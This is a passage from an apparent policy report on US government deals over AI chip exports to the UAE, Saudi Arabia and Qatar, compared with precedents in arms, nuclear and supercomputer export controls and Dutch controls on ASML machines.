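The announced deals stalled until early October 2025, when BIS reportedly granted Nvidia its first licenses for the UAE, according to *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment* from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf. Bloomberg reported at the time that the licenses followed firm Emirati plans to invest a matching amount in the United States and did not cover chips for G42 itself. Microsoft has said it also received licenses in September 2025, for GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s.

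G42 and Humain got their approvals on November 19, 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The Washington Examiner rates the slightly older GB200 at 2.5 times an H100. At that ratio, each company's approval equaled about 87,500 H100s, which is more than the Diffusion Rule's basic quota for a country and slightly less than the doubled quota.

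The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about these requirements when Commerce announced the approvals, which suggests that some details were unsettled. The government has not published them, so outsiders can't tell, for example, whether the licenses allow unannounced inspections or how G42 must check a customer that rents its chips from abroad. Remote access and diversion to China were two of the main risks in the policy debate before the approvals, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*.

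American companies were also central to G42's plans for its chips. G42 (2025) said the decision would speed up Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster it is building for OpenAI on the Abu Dhabi campus, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners. An Emirati company can therefore own the site while an American one uses most of the computing power. This gives Washington some leverage, because it can pressure the American tenant under American law, but it also gives American companies a reason to lobby for more exports.

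The published evidence for the main commitments varies a good deal.

| Commitment | Made by | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve the Abu Dhabi campus for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | UAE | Official statement, May 2025 |
| Finance US data centers to match those in the UAE | UAE | Official statement, May 2025 |
| Allow 500,000 chips a year into the UAE, a fifth of them for G42 | United States | Press report of a draft, May 2025 |
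| Allow 35,000 GB300 equivalents each for G42 and Humain | United States | Official statement, November 2025 |
| Meet security and reporting requirements | G42 and Humain | Official statement, without the terms |
| Allow license-free chips for named recipients in the UAE | United States | Published regulation, July 2026 |
| Allow 300,000 chips into Qatar through 2028 | United States | Official statement, November 2026 |

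### From licenses to a list of names

On July 10, 2026, BIS went much further for the UAE with a new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). The rule moves the UAE out of two restricted country groups and into a favored one, Country Group A:5. This would normally have ended the license requirement for advanced chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of named recipients.

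The list of those who can receive advanced chips without a license has three parts. The first covers Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. The second covers G42 and its cloud business, Core42. The third covers eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries. The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, so G42 can't use its status to bring in chips for an unlisted customer.

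Emirati state-owned corporations do not qualify as government agencies, so a ministry in Abu Dhabi can import the chips without a license while a state oil company has to apply for one. BIS also lets the Emirati military have these chips without a license, although it requires sellers of the weaker H200 to certify that no military will use them in China. BIS treats the two countries differently because the UAE is a US defense partner, which it evidently trusts.

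G42 and Core42 are on the list only until April 6, 2027, and must apply to stay on it if they have not become American companies by then. BIS did not explain what becoming an American company would involve. Moving a headquarters would be a much bigger step than setting up a subsidiary in Delaware, but neither seems likely to reduce the risk of chips being diverted from a building in Abu Dhabi. Becoming American would, however, put more of each company within reach of American courts and tax collectors.

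Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not mention the Defense and Energy Departments, which take part in ordinary license reviews. Unlike a license, the list sets no limit on the number of chips or their value. G42 went from a maximum of 35,000 GB300 equivalents to no published maximum in less than eight months. BIS can still require a license if it has concerns about a particular use or user. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that the new access applies only to approved entities.

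BIS justified the rule by citing the UAE's export controls, its commercial ties with the United States and its help against Iran, including a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign there. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presents the easier access as a reward for that help. This motive is plausible, and *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the change to the UAE's growing importance in Washington's Iran strategy. But a reward for past help does not oblige the UAE to do anything more, and *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) says it is unclear what the United States got in return. The only obvious leverage Washington kept is the expiry date for G42.

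### Qatar and the price in investment

Saudi Arabia and Qatar have not received the same treatment. Saudi Arabia's Humain still needs licenses, and Qatar's deal looks more like the reported Emirati draft of 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department agreed on November 23, 2026 to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 can go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centers in Qatar operated by American companies. So two-thirds would go to American operators, compared with four-fifths in the Emirati draft.

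The Qatari deal sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026) reports that the two governments signed an agreement and a memorandum of understanding, which together cover AI and critical minerals. A week later, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) adds the Israeli and Qatari figures, although the Israeli figure is a business plan and the Qatari one is a ceiling that Commerce agreed to.

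Commerce also said the deal followed an economic partnership with Qatar worth "at least $1.2 trillion", including direct investment in the United States. It did not say that the chips depended on any part of this sum. The amount is more than five times Qatar's annual GDP, so it can hardly be a budget for investment over a few years. Such totals usually combine purchases, investments and expected trade over long periods.

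The Emirati pledge raises similar doubts. In March 2025 the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is $140 billion a year, about a quarter of its annual output. Its sovereign wealth funds are among the richest in the world, so it could finance part of the pledge from savings and borrowing. In the July rule, BIS valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. BIS seems to have counted much of the pledge as already invested.

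A pledge of this size is also hard to enforce through a chip license. If the UAE invested $100 billion in a year instead of $140 billion, BIS could withhold new approvals, but G42 would already have its chips, and the delay would also hurt the American companies on the campus. Officials would also have to decide whether to count money that an Emirati fund would have invested in American companies anyway. A matching data center is easier to check because it has a location and a power supply. The promise to match capacity is therefore more meaningful than the trillion-dollar totals, if both governments still intend to keep it.

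The UAE presents its investments as part of the bargain. Its ambassador in Washington, Al Otaiba (2025), responded to the G42 approval in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* by listing Emirati investments in American data centers, energy systems, chip factories and critical minerals. He described them as part of a long-term strategy but did not say that the UAE owed them in exchange for chips. ECRA probably would not allow BIS to require such investments.

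Gulf governments may be willing to pay for US protection as well as computing power. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations calls AI "the mother of all insurance policies" in Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing*. The theory, which Semafor described as untested in February 2026, is that Washington will be more likely to defend a country on which Google, Microsoft and OpenAI depend. If Gulf leaders believe this, they have a reason to want American tenants in their data centers even without a rule that favors those tenants. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute describes the American side of the bargain as "compute diplomacy" in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman 2026).

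### What had arrived by late 2026

The Abu Dhabi campus has met its first target. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on December 8, 2026 that the first phase was complete, with two buildings for 200 megawatts (MW). In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the company still expected to have that capacity running in 2026. The 200 MW is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 percent of the planned campus.

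Finished buildings don't show how many chips they contain. If a GB300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the first phase's 200 MW would support roughly 100,000. The 35,000 that Commerce approved for G42 in November 2025 would use about 70 MW, or 140 MW if Commerce counted each pair of processors as one GB300. Either way, that approval was too small to fill the first phase. The remaining chips would have had to come through licenses for American companies or, since July 2026, the list.

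Some chips have reached the UAE. Microsoft was running American chips there before the May 2025 deals. Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* links to a Gulf News report, published by July 2026, in which Al Otaiba announced the first batch of next-generation chips under the partnership. No official count of deliveries to G42 appears to be public.

Humain announced in August 2026 that equipment with AMD's MI355X chips was live in Saudi Arabia and serving customers there and abroad, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. In October, Humain and Nvidia planned another 84 MW of computing, of which 50 MW, or about 60 percent, would serve an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At 2 kilowatts per chip, 84 MW is enough for about 42,000 chips, far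 fewer than the several hundred thousand that Nvidia announced in 2025, although that plan runs until 2030.

*Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes the Gulf's plans as a huge bet on Nvidia, which was in turmoil in November after its chief executive resigned. A deal with Washington permits a buyer to purchase chips but can't guarantee that the supplier will deliver them. Humain's AMD systems reduce that risk somewhat.

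The UAE's investment in the United States is harder to check than the construction. The UAE has announced many American projects, but there seems to be no public account that matches each data center in the UAE with one in the United States, or that separates new Emirati money from investments already planned. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the UAE has kept the most specific economic promise of May 2025.

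### The Emirati money in a Trump family business

While the two governments were negotiating over chips, companies under Sheikh Tahnoon were doing business with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, helped found.

The larger transaction became public only in January 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that an investment company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. Eric Trump, the president's son, had signed the agreement four days before the January 2025 inauguration. According to the newspaper, $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family entities, and G42 executives took seats on World Liberty's board.

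The other transaction was public at the time. In May 2025, World Liberty announced that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Tahnoon also chairs, would use World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The issuer of USD1 promises to exchange each coin for a dollar, and can keep the interest on the dollars it holds in the meantime. At an assumed 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as Binance kept the coins.

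Critics say the payments may have influenced the chip deal. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the share purchase corruption and demanded that the administration reverse its decision to sell the chips. World Liberty denied any connection between the investment and chip policy, and said neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in the transaction. Trump said he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business. The White House has repeatedly said that his assets are in a trust his children manage and that he has no conflicts of interest.

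The evidence shows an overlap of people and dates but not an exchange. The New York Times, which investigated the chip and stablecoin deals in September 2025, found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one in return for the other. The administration had other reasons to approve the chips, since it wanted Gulf investment and American companies wanted the sales. But a president can have a conflict of interest without making an explicit trade. Tahnoon led the most important Emirati chip buyer while his money was making the president's family richer, and nobody had to tell the officials who judged G42's security about a private share sale.

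The July 2026 rule adds to the concern. Besides putting G42 on the list, BIS announced that it "intends to favorably review" applications for chip exports to the UAE that involve MGX. This does not show that the stablecoin deal influenced BIS's decision, since MGX is a major investor in AI and would be an obvious applicant in any case. But BIS did not explain why MGX in particular deserved a promise in advance.

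### Attempts to make the deals into a system

The administration has tried to generalize its approach. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program to help groups of American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. A chipmaker, a cloud company and an AI developer might apply together to supply a foreign health ministry. Their proposal would cover everything from chips and data centers to models, security and the medical software, and would name the countries they wanted to sell to.

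Commerce chooses which proposals to support, in consultation with other departments. The companies behind them can get help from American diplomats and may qualify for federal loans, loan guarantees or insurance against political risks. Trump's order requires the packages to comply with export controls, and the program does not replace export licenses. Washington charges for H200 sales to China and seeks investment from the Gulf, but under this program it may help finance the sale.

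Commerce asked for public comments on the program in October 2025. The program is for countries that could not afford a deal like the UAE's, and the Gulf deals have continued separately. Neither the July 2026 rule for the UAE nor Commerce's announcement of the Qatari deal mentions the program.

In March 2026 Reuters reported on a second idea, a draft rule that would have based what the buyer's side had to promise on the size of the order. Small orders would have gone through a simplified process. For 200,000 chips or more, the foreign government might have had to invest in American AI data centers or give security guarantees. The rule would have applied something like the Emirati bargain to every large buyer, and governments would have known the terms in advance, unlike in the private negotiations.

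Commerce withdrew the draft later that month, before publishing it. The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 bases license requirements on other criteria. Four days after that rule took effect, Commerce announced its 300,000-chip deal with Qatar. The deal would have exceeded the threshold in the March draft if officials had counted chips by country.

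## How have governments mediated sales of arms, nuclear technology and supercomputers?

U.S. law defines the government's role in arms and nuclear sales, including what the government can charge, what buyers must promise and when officials must notify Congress of a deal. Supercomputer sales in the 1980s were more like today's chip deals, because officials negotiated them case by case and kept many of the terms secret.

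### Two ways to sell a weapon

A foreign government can buy American weapons in two ways, both under the Arms Export Control Act (AECA). In a Foreign Military Sale, it buys them from the US government. The buyer sends a request, and the US government replies with a Letter of Offer and Acceptance listing the goods, estimated price and conditions. Once the buyer signs, the Pentagon usually orders the weapons from a manufacturer under its own purchasing rules and arranges delivery. These sales totaled $41.9 billion in fiscal year 2017, according to Defense News' *US makes it cheaper for foreign nations to buy American weapons* (2018).

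In a direct commercial sale, the buyer signs a contract with the manufacturer, which needs an export license from the State Department. This more closely resembles a chip sale, since a private company sells the goods and the government only permits the sale.

A government that sells weapons itself takes on duties that a licensing agency does not. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) warns that the United States might owe money if it broke a valid sales contract, for example if Congress canceled the deal after the buyer had signed. By contrast, the Commerce Department's chip deal with Qatar presumably gives Qatar no claim against the United States if Nvidia sells its whole supply to someone else.

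The AECA also requires the government to monitor what buyers do with American weapons. The Pentagon checks on those it sold, and the State Department checks on those sold commercially.

### What Congress hears, and when

The president must formally notify Congress of a large arms sale before the government makes its offer or, in a commercial sale, before the State Department issues the license. The notice period and the minimum sale value that requires notice depend on the buyer.

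| | NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 15 days | 30 days |
| Major defense equipment, such as fighter aircraft | $25 million | $14 million |
| Other defense articles and services | $100 million | $50 million |
| Design and construction, in government sales only | $300 million | $200 million |

In practice, since 2012 the State Department has told the two foreign affairs committees about major arms sales 20 to 40 days before it formally notifies Congress. If a member objects and places a "hold" on a sale, the department generally waits, although no law requires it to.

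Congress can also monitor a sale after letting it proceed without objection. If the leaders of both parties on either committee ask, the president must notify them 30 days before the weapons ship. If the government decides to send a more capable version than it described, it must report the change at least 45 days before delivery, and a large enough upgrade requires a new notice.

ECRA has no similar general procedure for Congress to review chip sales. A $300 million order of H200s for Malaysia would be six times the $50 million threshold at which the president must notify Congress of a sale of ordinary defense articles. The Commerce Department already has to notify Congress before it licenses certain exports of semiautomatic firearms worth $4 million or more. A bill called the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a similar review of chip exports.

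### Why Congress has never won a vote to block a sale

Congress can forbid an arms sale by passing a joint resolution of disapproval. Senate procedure makes it fairly easy to get a vote. If the Foreign Relations Committee has not reported the resolution after 10 days, a supporter can move to withdraw it from the committee, and debate on the resolution itself is limited to 10 hours. The House has no equivalent procedure for bypassing its committee.

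The greater difficulty is that the president, who proposed the sale, can veto a joint resolution and normally will. Congress then needs two-thirds of each chamber to override, so 34 senators can protect any sale. Congress once planned to use concurrent resolutions, which do not go to the president. But in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not overturn executive decisions without presenting the measure to the president, and Congress later rewrote the AECA to require joint resolutions. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint Resolutions of Disapproval Under the Arms Export Control Act* counts 172 concurrent and 102 joint resolutions since 1974, but no joint resolution has ever blocked a sale.

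Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, when President Reagan proposed to sell Saudi Arabia Sidewinder, Harpoon and Stinger missiles. The Senate passed a resolution against the sale by 73 to 22, and the House passed its own version by 356 to 62. Reagan vetoed the resolution but promised to leave out the Stingers, shoulder-fired missiles that terrorists could easily have carried off. The Senate then fell one vote short of overriding the veto, with 66 members in favor, and the rest of the sale went ahead.

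The president can also skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo did this in May 2019 for 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan. Congress passed three resolutions against them, President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him. In March 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared emergencies for sales to Israel, the UAE, Jordan and Kuwait. The Emirati sales included air defense radar and air-to-air missiles. Four months later, BIS let the UAE's armed forces import advanced chips without a license. BIS didn't need an emergency declaration because no law required it to wait for Congress.

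The notices to Congress also affect sales that Congress does not block. Dropping the Stingers was a real concession, and in 1981 Reagan won a Senate vote on surveillance aircraft for Saudi Arabia only after he made written commitments about the sale. Congress later required him to certify that those commitments had been met before the aircraft could be delivered. In 2016, after congressional objections to an offer of F-16 fighters to Pakistan, the State Department told Pakistan to pay with its own money instead of American military aid. The offer expired when Pakistan did not accept it in time.

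### What the government may charge for arms

Arms exporters pay the government too, but the AECA authorizes three main charges, and each has a published method of calculation.

Registration fees are the smallest charge. Section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act requires companies that make, export or broker defense articles to register with the State Department and pay a fee. Under the schedule that took effect in January 2025, a company pays $3,000 a year if it is new or had no recent approvals, and $4,000 if it had up to five. Companies with more approvals generally pay $4,000 plus $1,100 for each approval above five. A company with 25 approvals would therefore generally pay $26,000, regardless of the value of its exports.

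The administrative surcharge applies only when the government is the seller. *Reduction to the Foreign Military Sales (FMS) Administrative Surcharge Rate*, a memo from DSCA, the Pentagon agency that runs the program, says that the Arms Export Control Act requires these sales to cost the US government nothing and authorizes a surcharge to recover its expenses. According to DSCA, the rate was 2 percent before October 1977 and later 3 percent for standard items. In June 2018 it fell from 3.5 to 3.2 percent. Defense News calculated that this cut would have reduced surcharge revenue on the previous year's sales from about $1.46 billion to $1.34 billion.

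A separate surcharge pays for inspections, audits and contract management. ExecutiveGov reported that DSCA once lowered it after comparing past sales with past expenses. A charge meant to cover costs ought to be set this way, but nobody seems to have made such a comparison for the 15 percent share of H20 sales.

The Pentagon's surcharge on arms sales is also a percentage of the price, so a percentage alone doesn't make a charge improper. The surcharge on a $100 million missile sale is $3.2 million, twice that on a $50 million sale, although the larger sale surely doesn't cost the Pentagon exactly twice as much to handle. Unlike with the chip charges, the government does the buying, contracting and delivery in these arms sales, and must aim to break even across the program. At 3.2 percent, the charge on a $30,000 H200 would be $960, compared with up to $7,500 from the import duty.

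The third charge recovers development costs. Section 21 of the AECA requires the price in a government sale of major defense equipment to include a fair share of what the United States spent on research, development and setting up production. The usual calculation is simple:

Charge per unit = one-time development and production costs ÷ total units expected for all buyers

If the Pentagon spent $2 billion to develop a missile and expects manufacturers to make 10,000, each foreign buyer owes a charge of $200,000 per missile toward the development cost. The president can waive the charge in some cases, such as when imposing it would probably lose the sale. The Pentagon stopped collecting it on direct commercial sales in the early 1990s. This rationale gives little support for a charge on the H200, because Nvidia paid to develop that chip.

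### A treaty-like agreement before a reactor

Nuclear exports are the clearest precedent for brokering, because Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement between the US and the importing country's government before American firms can export reactors, their major components or nuclear fuel. The State Department negotiates the agreement with technical help from the Energy Department. The company still needs an export license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency.

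The law lists what the buyer's government must promise. A country without recognized nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at all its peaceful nuclear facilities, including those with no American equipment. It must keep American supplies physically secure and not use them for explosives or any other military purpose. It needs US consent to transfer them, to enrich the uranium further, or to reprocess used fuel, which can yield plutonium for bombs. If it tests a nuclear device or breaks its inspection agreement, the United States can demand the return of the material and equipment it supplied. Returning a reactor that had been running for ten years would be hard, but the buyer knows the terms in advance.

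Congress tightened its terms for nuclear exports in 1978, after India's 1974 nuclear test showed how weak the earlier promises were. The test used plutonium from a Canadian research reactor and heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes (Goswami 2026, *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*).

A standard nuclear cooperation agreement goes to Congress for 90 days in session and takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it, so the president has the same advantage as with arms sales. But if the agreement omits one of the required promises, it takes effect only if Congress votes to approve it. The 2008 agreement with India needed that approval because India would not open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors. The president therefore needed a majority in both chambers, which gave Congress real power over the terms.

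The UAE signed a section 123 agreement with the United States in 2009 and went beyond the legal minimum by promising not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its territory. South Korean companies led the construction of its reactors, but the agreement still mattered because the project used American technology and components. US rules cover Taiwanese chips made with American technology for a similar reason. The UAE's nuclear promises are public, but outsiders don't have the text of the 2025 AI framework, so they can't tell whether the US government could demand any chips back.

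The comparison with nuclear technology is imperfect because a country orders a few reactors over several decades, while new chips appear every year. An agreement that took years to negotiate might cover only obsolete products by the time it took effect. There is also no equivalent of the IAEA for data centers. But neither problem justifies keeping the UAE's basic commitments on chips secret.

### The Cray that India wanted

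In the mid-1980s India asked to buy an American supercomputer, the two-processor Cray Research X-MP/24, to forecast the monsoon. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, the machine could produce a 10-day forecast in five hours. The request alarmed Washington because the machine could also help design nuclear weapons or break codes, and India bought most of its arms from the Soviet Union.

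Officials therefore clearly acted as brokers, negotiating safeguards with the Indian government. A letter to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi in the National Security Archive, apparently sent by Reagan in March 1987, makes the sale "contingent on an appropriate safeguards agreement", which the two sides had negotiated in New Delhi the previous December. The details were secret. According to the Monitor, the United States had stopped insisting that Americans operate the computer or make surprise inspections, because India objected that both would infringe on its sovereignty.

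On October 9, 1987, days before Gandhi was due in Washington, the United States and India signed one agreement on the supercomputer sale and another on future computer exports. India had settled for the less powerful, single-processor X-MP/14 for $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. In a letter to Reagan that month, held by the National Security Archive (1987), Gandhi said he hoped the United States would upgrade the computer quickly.

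When a member of India's upper house asked why the government had accepted an inferior computer, the minister K. Natwar Singh told the Rajya Sabha (1987) that the X-MP/14 met India's needs and had processors identical to those of the X-MP/24. The smaller machine did give India the same technology, but with less computing power. Nvidia took a similar approach decades later with its weakened chips for China.

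The computer went to India's National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting, which gives its dedication date as March 25, 1989. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, report that the computer was under direct US security until 1994 and that Washington barred its use for space and nuclear research. This is hard to reconcile with the concessions reported in 1986, unless Americans guarded the machine without operating it or Washington later got tougher terms.

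The restrictions seem to have had some effect. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) reports that in 1992 the Indian press complained that engineers working on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles had been refused time on the computer. Cray cited the complaints as proof that its safeguards worked. The complaints show that at least one military request was turned away, though a user who lied about a calculation might have been harder to catch.

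The next sale failed. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but officials in Washington argued for two years over how to prevent its use for nuclear weapons and missiles, and India pulled out in December 1992. By then the computer was so outdated that Cray could not find another buyer.

Meanwhile, Indian scientists had spent about the same sum developing their own supercomputer, the Param, by linking up to 256 small, widely available computers. Auerbach reported that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy, and that a Param cost $350,000. If the comparison used peak speeds, it probably overstated the Param's advantage, since many programs are hard to divide among 256 processors. Cray's Lisa Kjaer complained that Washington had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Gary Milhollin, who ran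 a group opposed to nuclear proliferation, thought the outcome vindicated the policy, arguing that India's ability to make a weaker machine was no reason to sell it a better one.

US officials told The Washington Post that another American company, Digital Equipment, shipped a supercomputer to the same institute in Bangalore in 1996. The Post's article, *Made in America* (1998), called the institute a key missile research site. No official assessment of the safeguards on the first Cray appears to be public. Goswami rates the wider effort to deny countries supercomputers as moderately effective, because the suppliers controlled the key technology but buyers could turn to countries outside the system.

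### Getting Japan to impose the same terms

Only the United States and Japan made supercomputers in the early 1980s, so US conditions on the sale of a Cray to India would have achieved little if India could have bought an unrestricted computer from Japan. The United States therefore sought a common policy with Japan in 1984. Both countries would forbid foreign buyers to give access to people from states under CoCom controls, the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc and other communist countries. This restriction also covered Chinese nationals, and it dealt with the same problem as BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access.

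The arrangement was secret, and the United States was slow to apply the same rule at home. The State Department's declassified *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* papers (1985) record that Japan had already refused about three dozen visa applications to keep users from the embargoed countries off its supercomputers. The United States had 65 of the 109 American-made supercomputers outside the Defense Department, and had let scientists from those countries use American machines for hundreds of hours. Officials worried that Japan would stop enforcing the restrictions if the United States did not adopt them too.

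*U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) describes the opposite complaint from American manufacturers, who said Japan enforced the guidelines loosely and so let its companies sell where American companies could not. In November 1986, when India was considering a Japanese machine, the American and Japanese governments agreed on ground rules for competing over that sale. Washington soon complained that the Japanese were not following them.

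By 1991 the main worry had shifted from the Soviet bloc to the spread of nuclear weapons, and more of the arrangement was public. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) announced that the arrangement applied to computers above 195 million theoretical operations per second. Exports to countries of concern, such as those that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, required strict safeguards, and the two governments would consult before each one. The Commerce Department was to publish the details for exporters.

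The United States and Japan consulted each other, but neither had a veto. In 1993 the United States raised its threshold to 2,000 million operations without Japan's agreement. Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500 million (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*).

Even when suppliers agreed on terms, they needed access to the buyer's computer to enforce them. China allowed no American checks after delivery until 1998, and in 2002 a Commerce Department official testified that China was still denying access to advanced computers with potential military uses.

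IBM's sales to Chinese weather forecasters used a different method. Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM employee in Beijing, told the computing news site The Next Platform that the export terms required an American citizen to check the computer's logs. Every three months, he sorted the programs by type and user and wrote a report, which IBM passed to the US government. He never saw anything suspicious. The arrangement gave Washington regular information without surprise inspections, but it relied on IBM's employee to monitor its customer. It would also be harder to repeat in a data center that rents H200s to hundreds of companies, where an inspector can't compare every program with a single approved purpose.

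### The systems side by side

The main difference between the chip deals and arms or nuclear sales is that the executive branch has to tell Congress much less about the chip deals beforehand. The H200 policy is more transparent than the Gulf deals because BIS published the policy's conditions and the duty rate is public.

| Sale | Seller | Legal basis | Payment to the US government | Notice to Congress | Published terms | Inspection |
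|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Military Sales | US government | AECA | Price, surcharges and often development costs | 15 or 30 days for large sales | Notices of large sales | Pentagon monitoring |
| Direct commercial arms sales | American company | AECA | Registration fee | 15 or 30 days for large sales | Notices of large sales | State Department monitoring |
| Nuclear exports | American company | Atomic Energy Act, section 123 | None under the agreement | 90 days in session, or a vote to approve | Full agreement | IAEA |
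| First Cray for India, 1987 | Cray Research | Export Administration Act | None known | None known | Few at the time | Reported US security on site until 1994 |
| H200s for China | Nvidia | ECRA and Section 232 | 25 percent import duty | None required for each license | Licensing rule and duty rate | Sample tests in the United States, with checks in China dependent on access |
| Chips for the Gulf | Nvidia, AMD and others | ECRA | None known, but large investment pledges | None required for each license | 2026 rule for the UAE, and summaries of other deals | Security and reporting duties, with few details public |

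## What do other governments do, and what do international trade rules allow?

Other governments also set terms for private sales of chip technology, though none appears to have taken a percentage of the price as Washington did. The Netherlands has restricted its leading chip machine maker under American pressure, Taiwan and Japan have used export permits in diplomatic disputes, and China has told an American company how to treat its Chinese customers. International trade rules permit taxes on exports more readily than refusals to allow exports, and licenses given in return for investment least readily.

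### The Dutch license for ASML's machines

The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. Its most advanced models use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and its older ones use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. A Chinese factory with enough of these machines could make its own advanced chips, so licensing one machine may matter more in the long run than licensing a shipment of H200s.

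The United States began pressing the Dutch government over chip-equipment sales to China years before restricting AI chips. In 2018, the Netherlands licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, according to Segal (2020) in *Cyber Week in Review*. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo then lobbied the Dutch government and White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with the prime minister. The license lapsed, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

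The Netherlands then introduced its own export control on advanced chipmaking equipment. In *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), the Dutch government announced that, for national security reasons, exporters would need national authorization from September 1, 2023. Companies apply to the Central Import and Export Office, as Bird & Bird's *Dutch national additional export control measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* explains. The rule applies to exports outside the European Union, and officials review applications case by case. In *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the government stressed that the measure "is not an export ban".

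The Dutch government, like the American one, can revoke an export license after granting it. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the government had partly revoked a license for two DUV models, which affected a few Chinese customers. DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) reports that the machines cost €80 million to €90 million each and cites a Bloomberg report that the Dutch acted under American pressure.

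Adopting American controls had one advantage for the Dutch government, which regained authority over some of ASML's exports. In October 2023 the United States extended its own rules to some older DUV machines, so ASML had to ask Washington for permission to ship them from the Netherlands. Those rules exempt equipment that the exporting country controls itself, so when the Dutch added two older models to their list in September 2024, the decision moved back to The Hague. In its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), ASML called this a technical change and said it expected no effect on its finances.

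| Equipment | Who decides on exports to China |
|---|---|
| EUV machines | The Netherlands |
| DUV machines, NXT:2000i and later models | The Netherlands, under its September 2023 rule |
| DUV machines, NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | The Netherlands since September 7, 2024, and the United States before that |
| Certain measuring and inspection equipment | The Netherlands since April 1, 2025 |

The last row comes from the Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025), which says the extension covered only a few technologies. Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) reports that in January of that year the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, said the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that he expected the same from Trump. He also said the Netherlands and the United States were aligned on China policy, so the Dutch restrictions may not all be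 concessions.

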